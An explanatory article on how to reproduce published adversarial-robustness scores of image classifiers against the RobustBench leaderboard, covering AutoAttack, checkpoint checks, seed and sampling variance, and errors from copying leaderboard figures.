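# Reproducing Published Adversarial-Robustness Scores Against Public Leaderboards

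## Robust accuracy and the public leaderboards

An image classifier is a computer program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Its adversarial robustness is how well it still picks the right class when someone alters the picture slightly to cause an error. Researchers measure this as the percentage of test pictures the model classifies correctly despite such changes, and public leaderboards rank models by that percentage. The main leaderboard for image classifiers is RobustBench, which academics at Tübingen, Princeton and the Swiss institute EPFL set up in 2020. Many of the ranked models are free to download, so anyone with a suitable graphics processor can repeat the test and compare the result with the published figure. The two figures rarely match exactly, for reasons that range from harmless rounding in the hardware to serious problems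 such as an attack too weak to find errors that exist.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, for a total of 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually scale these numbers to lie between 0 and 1. The classifier uses them to compute one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score.

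*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, defines a successful attack on a picture x with correct label y as a change δ, from a set Δ of permitted changes, such that the classifier's answer for x + δ is not y. The altered picture x + δ is called an adversarial example, and Δ is called the threat model. Researchers keep Δ small enough that the correct label should stay the same for every change in it, because a changed answer would not be an error if the correct label had changed too.

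Two threat models dominate the literature. Both limit the size of the perturbation δ to at most ε, but they measure size differently. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single colour value. With ε = 8/255, the attacker may alter all 3,072 values at once, each by at most 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it limits the total change across all values. With ε = 0.5, the attacker could change one value by half its range and leave the rest alone, or change every value equally by about 2.3 steps.

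Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, strictly defined, is the share that it classifies correctly under every change in Δ. Δ includes leaving the image unchanged, so an image that the model misclassifies without any modification counts against both figures, and robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. It can be much lower, as in the last entry of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table, where a network with ordinary training and no defence has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero at 8/255.

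Both figures belong to one checkpoint, the file of a model's trained weights. Training involves random choices, so two runs of the same recipe produce checkpoints with different robust accuracies, even when the evaluation is identical. Checking a leaderboard score therefore requires testing the same checkpoint again.

### Why every published figure is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is defined over every change in Δ, and there are far too many to try. Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly is intractable in general. For the norm-based threat models, it is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, so no known method has a running time that stays manageable as the problem grows. Exact methods exist for small networks but do not scale to those on the leaderboards.

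Evaluators therefore attack the model and count the images it still classifies correctly. The most common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at the original picture or a random point close to it. It computes the direction in which the colour values must change to raise the model's loss, a measure of how wrong the answer is. It takes a small step in that direction, moves the result back to the nearest permitted picture if the step went outside Δ, and repeats, often a hundred times or more. If the answer changes, the attack has found an adversarial example and the image counts as an error. If it does not, a different attack, or the same one with another step size, might still have succeeded. The share of images still classified correctly is thus an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a better attack may lower it.

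In a demonstration in the *RobustBench* documentation, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues attack a well-known 2019 checkpoint on 50 CIFAR-10 images. Plain PGD at 8/255 gives a robust accuracy of 58%, or 29 images. They then run two stronger gradient attacks on the same images. Of the 46 images that the model classifies correctly without an attack, the first attack breaks 19 and the second breaks one of the remaining 27, leaving 26 images, or 52%. Both percentages are valid upper bounds on the same model's robust accuracy on these images. Neither matches the checkpoint's leaderboard figure of 59.53%, which comes from all 10,000 test images.

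Certified methods prove for some images that no permitted change can alter the model's answer, and the share of such images is a lower bound on robust accuracy. This bound is often far below the true value, especially when the model was not trained with the certificate in mind, and RobustBench does not measure it. One entry on the CIFAR-10 table, trained for provable robustness, has both a certified accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%, which leaves only 40 images in 10,000 unresolved, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. No comparable pair of bounds is available for the models near the top of the table. Strong attacks do tend to give similar results. In 2021, the best and second-best attacks on one much-studied CIFAR-10 model differed by 0.03 percentage points. This agreement is reassuring, but it does not prove that the scores are accurate, since several attacks may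 miss the same errors.

Two laboratories can publish different robust accuracies for the same checkpoint even if neither made a mistake. If their attacks differ, the lower figure is the better estimate, provided the altered images stay within the perturbation limit. If they used the same attack with the same settings on the same images, the figures should be almost equal, and a gap of one percentage point needs an explanation.

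### AutoAttack and the table of reported scores

Figures from different papers are comparable only if everyone uses the same attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune. The first is Auto-PGD (APGD), a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, using the cross-entropy loss familiar from training. The second is APGD with a different loss, which tries to push each image towards nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, with up to 5,000 queries to the model per image. Each attack runs only on the images that survived the previous ones, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all four.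 The variety matters because different attacks break different images. On a 2018 model that became a standard test case, the four attacks used singly left robust accuracies of 44.75%, 44.28%, 44.75% and 53.10%, and together they left 44.04%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models and compared each result with the robust accuracy reported in the model's own paper. AutoAttack gave a lower figure for all but one model. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight of them. For the one exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the reported one, which came from a PGD variant with 180 restarts, an attack that needs much more computation.

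Croce and Hein (2020) put the comparison from *AutoAttack* online as a running table, where they warn that a reported figure may come from a subset of the test images or from a different model trained with the same defence. They had also retrained a few of the models. The "reported" column therefore does not isolate the strength of the attack, and a gap of a point or two could have several causes. Random sampling of 1,000 images can alone shift a percentage by that much. It cannot account for the much larger gaps, which arose because the original attacks had missed many errors. One defence fell from a reported 71.22% to 1.35%, and another from 65.04% to 56.29%.

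The same table shows early signs of improvement. In seven of its 44 rows for CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, all from 2020 papers, the reported figure and the AutoAttack figure match to two decimal places, most likely because authors had begun to run AutoAttack themselves before publishing.

RobustBench grew out of this table. It adopted AutoAttack as its standard test in October 2020. Croce and Hein kept updating their own CIFAR tables until September 2021, then referred readers to RobustBench. The new leaderboard has no column for the scores that papers originally claimed, but its data files have a field for them. The file for one 2020 model has 58 under "reported" and 53.42 under AutoAttack.

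### What RobustBench admits

RobustBench covers three image datasets. CIFAR-10 has an L-infinity table with a limit of 8/255 and an L2 table with a limit of 0.5. CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes, has an L-infinity table with a limit of 8/255. ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, has an L-infinity table with a limit of 4/255. Separate tables rank models on common non-adversarial corruptions such as fog or blur. The CIFAR evaluations use all 10,000 test images, so each image accounts for 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. Attacking all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take too long, so the maintainers published a fixed random sample of 5,000, in which each image accounts for 0.02 percentage points.

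Three rules restrict which models may enter. A model's gradients with respect to its input must generally be nonzero, because gradient attacks rely on them; some defences that round the input to coarse levels break this rule. The model must also compute its answer deterministically, because a randomised model may give different answers to the same picture, which makes standard attacks much weaker and changes the definition of robust accuracy. The computation may not contain an optimisation loop, because obtaining gradients through one is very hard or takes a lot of computation. In the experience of Croce and colleagues, defences that break these rules mostly make attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust. They acknowledge that the rules could steer researchers away from certain ideas, and say they will relax the rules once a reliable standard test exists for the excluded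 models. The rules help anyone repeating an evaluation, because a deterministic model has a single true robust accuracy for a given set of images.

A new entry also needs a public paper and a checkpoint. Authors can compute their clean and robust accuracy with the benchmark's software and submit the result as a claim, and the maintainers then run the standard evaluation independently. Authors who want to keep their weights private can send them only to the maintainers. An entry can appear temporarily without weights if its authors have run AutoAttack themselves, but it is marked "unverified", and the maintainers may remove it if no checkpoint follows.

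Most of the checkpoints are in the Model Zoo, a collection that the RobustBench software can download and load by name. This saves users from rebuilding models by hand, which is error-prone because released models differ in small details of architecture and in how they rescale their input. In spring 2026 the Zoo had 76 models for the 99 rows of the CIFAR-10 L-infinity table. Some of the missing models had not been added yet, and others were missing because their authors did not want them included.

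### Reading one row

In April 2026, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, a 2024 paper, had the top entry in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 L-infinity table.

| Column | Top entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 93.68% | Clean accuracy |
| AutoAttack robust accuracy | 73.71% | Share of images that survive all four attacks |
| Best known robust accuracy | 73.71% | Lowest figure from any accepted evaluation |
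| AA eval. potentially unreliable | × | AutoAttack raised no warning |
| Extra data | × | No additional real images in training |
| Architecture | WideResNet-94-16 | Network type, with its depth and width |
| Venue | ICML 2024 | Where the paper appeared |

The model misclassifies 632 of the 10,000 images before any attack. AutoAttack causes it to misclassify another 1,997, leaving 7,371 classified correctly. According to a note under the title, training used 300 million synthetic images, which evidently do not count as extra data.

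The warning column is based on a comparison between attacks in AutoAttack. Square Attack uses only the model's output scores, so it should be weaker than attacks that use gradients. If it lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have run, the gradients are probably misleading and the reported robust accuracy may be too high. About a third of the rows, mostly older ones, have "Unknown" in this column.

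The two robust accuracies differ when somebody has found a better attack. RobustBench accepts outside evaluations, including adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence, and describes these as complementary to AutoAttack. It ranks models by the best known figure. The model in second place has a higher AutoAttack score (75.28%) than the leader, but ranks lower because its best known figure is only 73.10%. Usually the difference between the two figures is tiny. For the leading CIFAR-100 model, RobustBench lists 42.67% under AutoAttack and 42.66% as best known, after an outside attack caused the model to misclassify one more image. The tables in the Model Zoo documentation have a single column for robust accuracy, which gives the best known figure. Someone who re-runs AutoAttack may therefore get a different result from the one in that column only because the listed figure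 comes from a different attack.

The top row is also not necessarily the best published result. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a clean accuracy of 95.76%. The model was still not on the leaderboard in April 2026.

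## How a checkpoint is checked against its leaderboard entry

A single command repeats the leaderboard's evaluation for a checkpoint in the Model Zoo. The RobustBench documentation by Croce and colleagues gives an example for Salman2020Do_R18, a small ImageNet network (a ResNet-18) that Salman and colleagues released with a 2020 paper on reusing robust models for other tasks. The command sets the model, the dataset, the threat model (L-infinity), the number of images (5,000), the perturbation limit (0.0156862745, which is 4/255), the batch size (128) and the folder that holds the images. It outputs the model's clean accuracy and robust accuracy. The Model Zoo lists a clean accuracy of 52.92% (2,646 images) and a robust accuracy of 25.32% (1,266 images) for this model.

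When the new robust accuracy doesn't match the leaderboard entry, comparing the two totals does little to identify the cause. A mismatched result of 27%, for example, could come from the wrong weights, different images, a smaller perturbation limit or a missing attack. It is safer to check in stages, starting with the one that takes the least work, and to keep a record of each.

| Stage | Expected for Salman2020Do_R18 | What to log |
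|---|---|---|
| Load the weights | ResNet-18 from the ImageNet L-infinity table | Model ID, fingerprint of the weights file, library versions |
| Measure clean accuracy | 52.92% | Right or wrong answer for every image |
| Match the test images | RobustBench's fixed 5,000 | Image IDs, preprocessing |
| Set up the attack | Standard AutoAttack at 4/255 | Norm, limit, AutoAttack version, seed, batch size |
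| Run the attack | 25.32% | Accuracy after each of the four attacks, warnings, GPU, run time |
| Measure the changes | No colour value moves by more than 0.01569 | Largest change, range of values, the altered images |
| Compare with the entry | Within an image or two | Column, date of the leaderboard |

### Loading the weights and measuring clean accuracy

A model ID identifies a checkpoint only in combination with the dataset and threat model, so the log must include all three. Rice2020Overfitting, for example, is the ID of three different networks in the Model Zoo: a WideResNet-34-20 with 53.42% robust accuracy in the CIFAR-10 L-infinity table, a much smaller network with 67.68% in the L2 table, and another small one with 18.95% on CIFAR-100. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents of the weights file, is better still because two groups can compare hashes to check whether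 they tested the same file.

The log should also include the software version. The Zoo keeps its weights on Google Drive. Croce and colleagues warn that automatic downloads may fail with the stable release, version 1.0, and recommend installing the latest code from GitHub instead. That code changes over time, so someone who repeats the check a year later may install a different version.

Some evaluators prefer to load the weights with the original authors' code or with code they wrote themselves. This takes longer, but it does not depend on the Zoo's version of the architecture being right. A good test is to load the weights both ways and compare the class scores on a few hundred images. If the scores match apart from rounding, the two versions use the same architecture and input rescaling, and any remaining difference in robust accuracy must come from the images or the attack.

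Clean accuracy is checked next because it needs only one pass through the test images and involves no random choices. On CIFAR-10 it should match the leaderboard exactly. On ImageNet the predictions for a few images may differ, since library versions can resize images differently. A large gap points to a basic fault, such as the wrong weights, class labels in the wrong order or colour values on the wrong scale. Running a long attack before fixing the fault would waste time.

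Matching the listed clean accuracy does not prove that the right checkpoint was loaded. In the CIFAR-10 L-infinity table, Addepalli2021Towards_WRN34 and Chen2020Efficient have the same architecture (WideResNet-34-10) and the same clean accuracy (85.32%), but their robust accuracies are 58.04% and 51.12%. Someone who loaded one in place of the other would match the listed clean accuracy but miss the robust accuracy by almost seven points. Checking the hash would reveal the mistake, and so would comparing the misclassified images, because two independently trained networks rarely fail on exactly the same ones.

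### Matching the images and the attack

The RobustBench software downloads the CIFAR test sets automatically. ImageNet's licence does not allow this, so users must obtain the validation images themselves and unpack them into the expected folders. Croce and colleagues supply the IDs of their 5,000 images and code to load them. A different random 5,000 would test the model equally well, but the score would be harder to compare with the leaderboard entry. At a robust accuracy of about 25%, scores on two random samples of that size differ by roughly 0.7 points on average, or more than 30 images, whereas changing the attack's random seed moves the result by about one image.

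With AutoAttack, the only settings to match are the norm, the perturbation limit and the version, and the documentation has misleading examples for the last two. Its short CIFAR-10 demonstration uses a "custom" version with only two of the four attacks, so copying it will tend to give a robust accuracy that is too high. The sample code for adding a new ImageNet model uses the CIFAR-10 values of 10,000 images and a limit of 8/255, but the ImageNet leaderboard uses 5,000 images and 4/255. The documented command for Salman2020Do_R18 has the correct values.

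AutoAttack's automatic checks for unsuitable models date from September 2021, according to the release notes that Ecosyste.ms reproduces, so a log from an older copy will contain no warnings even for a model that should trigger them.

### Running the attack

Croce and colleagues timed the standard evaluation for four models, each on a single Nvidia V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017.

| Network | Dataset and norm | Images that survive | Run time |
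|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet, L-infinity | about 1,270 of 5,000 | 1.6 hours |
| WideResNet-34-10 | CIFAR-100, L-infinity | about 2,880 of 10,000 | 6.6 hours |
| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | about 6,280 of 10,000 | 11.8 hours |
| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10, L2 | about 7,880 of 10,000 | 15.1 hours |

The documented command uses the ResNet-18, so it needs less than two hours. Run time depends on the size of the network and on how robust it is, because only the surviving images go through all four attacks. The last two rows show the effect of robustness, since the networks have the same architecture and both runs took just under seven seconds per surviving image. An evaluator can use such an estimate to plan a run and to check it afterwards. An evaluation that finishes in a tenth of the expected time on similar hardware has probably skipped images or attacks.

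Recording the accuracy after each attack, as well as the final accuracy, helps locate the cause of a mismatch. If two runs agree after the first attack but not after the second, the search can start with the second attack.

### Checking the altered images

AutoAttack's log ends with a line about the images it has produced. In the documentation's demonstration, the largest L-infinity change is 0.03137, which matches the limit of 8/255 to five decimals. No value is "nan" (not a number, a sign that a calculation failed), and all colour values lie between 0 and 1. For Salman2020Do_R18, the largest change should be 0.01569 (4/255).

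If the maximum perturbation exceeds the limit, the attack violated the threat model, so the robust accuracy is too low and does not count. A maximum well below the limit suggests that the attacker had less room than the leaderboard allows, which makes the model look more robust than it is. This check would reveal the mistake if someone had copied the ImageNet sample code with its limit of 8/255.

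The log line comes from the same software as the attack, so a bug could affect both. AutoAttack returns the altered images, so the evaluator can easily do an independent check by saving them, measuring their distance from the originals with separate code, and running the model on them again. The files should keep full numerical precision, because an ordinary image format rounds every colour value to one of 256 levels, which can undo an attack.

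An evaluator who finds a lower robust accuracy than the leaderboard's can also settle the dispute by sharing the saved images, but one who finds a higher robust accuracy has no comparable evidence.

### Choosing the column and comparing image by image

The result of an AutoAttack re-run should be compared with the leaderboard's AutoAttack column, not with the best known figure in the Model Zoo tables. In 2021, the leaderboard's third-placed CIFAR-10 model had 64.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack but a best known figure of 64.58%, because its developers had also evaluated it with another attack, MultiTargeted. An exact re-run of AutoAttack would therefore have come out six images higher than the figure in the Zoo table. For some later models, the two figures differ by more than three percentage points.

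Even in the right column, two runs with the same total may disagree on individual images. Suppose one run leaves 1,266 images correct and another leaves 1,264. They may disagree on just two images, or the first may have broken 40 that the second missed while the second broke 42 others. One would expect two disagreements from random choices in the attack, but 82 would suggest that the set-ups differ, even though the robust accuracies are only 0.04 percentage points apart.

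The leaderboard's data files have only totals for these attacks, so comparing results image by image requires a second run or the maintainers' altered images. Running the attacks once with the Zoo's code and once with the original authors' code gives a useful comparison. The evaluator can also combine the two runs by counting only the images the model classified correctly in both, which gives an upper bound on robust accuracy at least as low as the bound from either run alone.

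### The same weights or the same recipe

All of this assumes that the evaluator has the released weights. Two studies, now several years old, show how much the score can change when someone retrains the model from the published recipe.

In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 CIFAR-10 models to study how robustness grows with computing power. One model followed a 2021 recipe by Gowal and colleagues, which used a WideResNet-70-16, one million synthetic images and 400 passes through the data. The published robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 63.58%, but the new model reached 59.92%, and the best of all 320 reached 60.14%. Debenedetti's team had written their training code from scratch, using the original papers and released code as a guide. They double-checked the architecture and settings but did not find the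 cause of the gap.

They suspect that the recipe is sensitive to small changes in the set-up, but an undiscovered difference between the two programs would explain the result equally well. They also had no repeated runs to show how much of the 3.66 points was due to chance, since training one such network took more than 16 days on four V100s, or over 1,500 GPU hours. The longest evaluation in the table above took 15.1 GPU hours. None of this casts doubt on the leaderboard's figures for Gowal and colleagues' released checkpoints, which anyone can load and attack.

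*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang et al., 2021) compared 21 published training methods and found batch sizes from 32 to 256, training lengths from 30 to 300 passes through the data, and three values of weight decay, a penalty that keeps the network's weights small. Two well-known programs for adversarial training differed in weight decay and in two details of how they generate adversarial examples during training. In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-10, these slight differences changed robust accuracy by about 5 points.

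Weight decay had the largest effect. For a WideResNet-34-10, increasing it from 0.0001 to 0.0005 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.43% to 52.19%, but clean accuracy only from 85.87% to 86.07%. A retrained model can therefore match the expected clean accuracy and still be several points off in robust accuracy.

Both studies predate the recipes at the top of today's leaderboard, so their numbers may not apply to those recipes, but the sensitivity remains. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) summarises Li and colleagues' 2025 study of TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training. At some combinations of batch size, learning rate and loss weighting, TRADES produced models with misleading gradients, which made them look more robust than they were. Retraining with slightly different settings can therefore change a score and also make it harder to measure.

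A check on released weights cannot establish whether the published code produced them. Talluri lists this among the field's untested assumptions and rates the risk as low to medium. Retraining addresses the question, but a failed attempt is hard to interpret, as the 59.92% result shows.

### Copying the figures instead

Many papers need robust accuracies for dozens of models and take them from the leaderboard without running anything. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) did this for 186 models in July 2026. Its aim was to measure how much clean accuracy robust models lose compared with ordinary ones, so the robust accuracies served mainly for ranking. At the average of the four run times above, re-running all 186 evaluations would take about 1,600 GPU hours, and the largest networks need far more than the average. Copying scores also makes it possible to include models whose weights are not in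 the Zoo.

Bunzel ranks models by the AutoAttack column and so names MeanSparse, a method that modifies a robust network after training, as the most robust on all four leaderboards. MeanSparse is not first on any of them when models are ranked by the best known figures.

| Leaderboard | MeanSparse, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, best known | Top model, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
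| CIFAR-10, L2 | 87.28% | 84.33% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 62.12% | 58.92% | 59.68% |

Other attacks have lowered MeanSparse's scores by 2.2 to 3.2 points, enough to move it out of first place in each table. The neighbouring column shows this drop, which re-running AutoAttack would not have revealed. The corrected ranking hardly changes Bunzel's main conclusion. In *VanillaBench*, the most robust model on each leaderboard trails the best ordinary model of its time by 4.0 to 21.0 points of clean accuracy. With the true leaders, the range is 4.0 to 20.9.

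Copying did more damage in *AUTO-ART*, which Talluri published in April 2026. It presents a tool for testing robustness and includes a list of reference values for ten CIFAR-10 models, taken from a leaderboard snapshot of March 2026. Three of the ten robust accuracies match other models' rows in the Zoo tables:

- Pang2022Robustness has 71.07%, the figure for Peng2023Robust. Its own is 63.35%.
- The WideResNet-28-10 of Rebuffi2021Fixing has 64.58%, which belongs to the much larger WideResNet-106-16 from the same paper. The correct value is 60.73%.
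- The ResNest-152 of Sehwag2021Proxy has 60.27% instead of 62.79%. The lower figure is that of a WideResNet-34-10, again from the same paper.

Talluri uses these values to validate RDI, a quick score that the tool computes from how far apart the classes lie in a network's internal representation. Talluri reports that RDI ranks the ten models much as AutoAttack does. Kendall's τ measures this agreement. It is the number of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the number of pairs. Ten models form 45 pairs. With the accuracies as printed, 42 pairs agree and 3 disagree, so τ is 39/45, or 0.87, close to Talluri's reported 0.82. With the three accuracies corrected, 35 agree and 10 disagree, and τ falls to 0.56. If the RDI scores do belong to the models named, RDI is a considerably less reliable shortcut than the paper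 suggests.

Talluri also reports that full AutoAttack on a WideResNet-28 took 2,310 seconds, or about 39 minutes, on an Nvidia A100. Croce and colleagues needed 11.8 hours for the same kind of network on a V100. The A100 is faster, but not 18 times faster, so Talluri's timing probably covers only part of the test set.

Using a program to read the figures from RobustBench's data files, and keeping the full model ID next to each one, would have prevented the mix-up of rows. Measuring only clean accuracy, which takes a single pass through the test images, would have exposed the error for one of the three models, Pang2022Robustness. Talluri's list gives its clean accuracy as 93.27%, which is again Peng2023Robust's figure, while the checkpoint's own is 89.01%. The list has the correct clean accuracy for the other two models, so only running the attack or rechecking the leaderboard could have shown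 that their robust accuracy was wrong.

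## How closely evaluations of the same weights agree

Two AutoAttack runs on the same checkpoint and images usually differ by only a few in the number of images the model still classifies correctly, even with different random seeds. On CIFAR-10, two different sets of strong attacks typically give counts within about ten images of each other. Changing the test images can move a score far more, by several percentage points when the sample is small.

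### Repeating the attack with a new seed

The random starting points of the gradient attacks and the random search in Square Attack depend on a seed, a number that the user can set. If the user doesn't set one, the software picks a new seed for each of the four attacks, according to Croce and Hein. An ordinary re-run therefore doesn't repeat the random choices behind the leaderboard's figure.

Croce and colleagues measured the effect by running the full evaluation with four seeds on each of four checkpoints.

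| Checkpoint | Mean of four runs | Standard deviation, points | Standard deviation, images | Listed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 62.82% | 0.016 | 1.6 | 62.80% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10, L2 | 78.80% | 0.000 | 0 | 78.80% |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 28.84% | 0.018 | 1.8 | 28.86% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet, L-infinity | 25.31% | 0.010 | 0.5 | 25.32% |

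The standard deviation is the typical distance of one run from the average. Two runs typically differ by √2 times as much, which is 2.3 images for the first checkpoint. All four listed scores are within two images of the four-run average. For the L2 checkpoint, all four runs gave the same total. The ImageNet figures are consistent with two runs having 1,265 surviving images and two having 1,266.

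The spread is small because chance decides the outcome for very few images. An image that survives a run with probability s adds s(1 − s) to the variance of the total. This is zero when s is 0 or 1 and at most 0.25, when s is 0.5. A standard deviation of 1.6 images means a variance of about 2.6, which ten of the 10,000 images would produce if each had a 50% chance of surviving. If the chance were 5%, it would take about 54 images.

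Four runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the results are normally distributed, a measured value of 1.6 images is compatible with a true value from about 1 to 6. Even 6 images is only 0.06 percentage points, but differences of this size can change the order of neighbouring rows. On the CIFAR-10 table, RobustBench lists one WideResNet-34-10 at 57.30% and the transformer XCiT-M12 at 57.27%, a difference of three images that a new pair of runs could easily reverse.

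Retraining a model changes the score much more. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal and colleagues (2020) trained the same WideResNet-28-10 ten times with one recipe and found a robust accuracy of 50.80% ± 0.23 on CIFAR-10. With extra training images, it was 58.41% ± 0.25. These spreads are about 15 times the seed effect in the first row of the table, but far smaller than the 3.66 points by which Debenedetti and colleagues fell short of a published score when they retrained a model. Their model was larger and used a different recipe, but the comparison suggests that chance in training probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall.

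### Authors' figures and leaderboard figures

A re-run with a new seed keeps the attack the same. Comparing an author's own evaluation with the leaderboard's often involves two different attacks. The 2020 paper by Gowal and colleagues is useful here because it gives two results for the same weights on the full test sets. One comes from the public AutoAttack software, the other from the authors' own set of three attacks:

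- APGD on the cross-entropy loss, with 5 restarts of 100 steps
- APGD on the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which compares the scores of the leading classes, also with 5 restarts of 100 steps
- MultiTargeted, a PGD attack that aims at particular wrong classes, with 10 restarts of 200 steps

This set of attacks omits FAB and Square Attack but uses more restarts for the gradient attacks. The last column below shows how many more images are classified correctly under AutoAttack than under this set. A negative number means fewer are.

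| Model | Dataset and norm | Authors' attacks | AutoAttack | Difference, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, extra data | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 65.87% | 65.88% | 1 |
| WideResNet-28-10, extra data | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 62.76% | 62.80% | 4 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 57.14% | 57.20% | 6 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 56.82% | 56.86% | 4 |
| WideResNet-70-16, extra data | CIFAR-10, L2 | 80.45% | 80.53% | 8 |
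| WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10, L2 | 74.45% | 74.50% | 5 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | MNIST, L-infinity | 96.38% | 96.34% | −4 |
| WideResNet-70-16, extra data | CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 37.70% | 36.88% | −82 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 30.67% | 30.03% | −64 |

On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, results from the two sets of attacks never differ by more than eight images. Gowal and colleagues also ran their attacks on two checkpoints from other groups that were already on the AutoAttack leaderboard. They got 53.38% against the leaderboard's 53.42% for one and 59.47% against 59.53% for the other, gaps of four and six images.

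Eleven rows of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 L-infinity table, from three papers led by Gowal or Rebuffi, give more pairs of this kind. In each row, the best known figure comes from the authors' combination of AutoAttack and MultiTargeted. It is lower than the AutoAttack figure by 1 to 13 images, with a median of 4. This sample is one-sided because the best known column shows an author's figure only when it is the lower one.

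The "best known" column also omits some lower figures given in the original paper. For the two L2 models in the table above, the Model Zoo lists the AutoAttack results, 80.53% and 74.50%, but the paper gives figures eight and five images lower.

Exact matches are weaker evidence of reproducibility than they appear. In the CIFAR tables that Croce and Hein used to maintain, 13 rows have a reported score identical to the AutoAttack score, and a fourteenth differs by one image (51.13% and 51.12%). Two independent runs that each have a standard deviation of 1.6 images would get the same total only about one time in six, so 14 independent pairs would produce two or three exact matches. Unless most of these models are as insensitive to the seed as the L2 checkpoint in the first table, many of the 13 matches probably come from copying one run's result or from runs with the same seed. The same applies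 to the AutoAttack column in Gowal and colleagues' paper, which matches Croce and Hein's tables to the last image for all nine models, so it would be wrong to count these as nine successful reproductions.

### The larger gap on CIFAR-100

The gaps of 82 and 64 images on CIFAR-100 have the opposite sign from those on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack succeeded on at least 82 images where the authors' attacks had failed against the first model, and at least 64 against the second. AutoAttack's figures are therefore the better estimates, and the Model Zoo lists them.

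The paper's main text, the leaderboard and the AutoAttack documentation give no reason for the gap. The number of classes is a plausible cause. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes for each image, so ten restarts of MultiTargeted are enough to aim at every one. CIFAR-100 has 99, so ten restarts can cover only about a tenth of them if each restart aims at one class. AutoAttack also tries just nine, but it picks the nine wrong classes that the model scores highest, which are usually the easiest to reach. Croce and Hein had switched two of their attacks to targeted versions in August 2020, partly so that AutoAttack would work on datasets with many classes. The paper's APGD attack on the DLR loss was still untargeted.

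The sizes of the two gaps fit this explanation. AutoAttack removed 2.2% of the images that had survived the authors' attacks on the first model and 2.1% on the second, and a weakness tied to the dataset would be expected to affect both models similarly. But FAB or Square Attack could also have found the extra errors. If most of them were logged during the targeted APGD attack, the choice of classes would be the likely reason.

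### The error from a limited sample of images

All comparisons so far use the same images in both evaluations. When the images differ, the score also depends on which ones the evaluator drew.

Suppose a model would survive the attack on a share p of all images of a certain kind. Draw one image at random and record 1 if the model survives and 0 if it doesn't. The average of this record is p. Its variance is the average squared distance from p, which is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², or p(1 − p). For n independent images the variances add up to np(1 − p). The robust accuracy is the total divided by n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error:

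standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model's true accuracy is p = 0.6 and it is tested on a random sample of n = 10,000 examples, the standard error of its score is √(0.24/10,000) = 0.0049, or 0.49 percentage points. About 95% of such samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of p.

| Images (n) | Value of one image, points | Standard error at p = 60% | Standard error at p = 30% | 95% of scores when p = 60% |
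|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 6.93 | 6.48 | 46.4% to 73.6% |
| 512 | 0.195 | 2.17 | 2.03 | 55.8% to 64.2% |
| 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 58.6% to 61.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 59.0% to 61.0% |

Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so halving it takes four times as many images. Measuring a robust accuracy of about 60% to within one percentage point either way, with 95% confidence, takes about 9,200 images, nearly the whole CIFAR-10 test set.

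The standard error of a full CIFAR-10 evaluation is 0.49 points, about 30 times the seed effect of 0.016 points. The standard error measures uncertainty about how the model would do on new photographs of the same kind. Re-running the leaderboard's evaluation uses the same 10,000 photographs, so this uncertainty does not affect the comparison.

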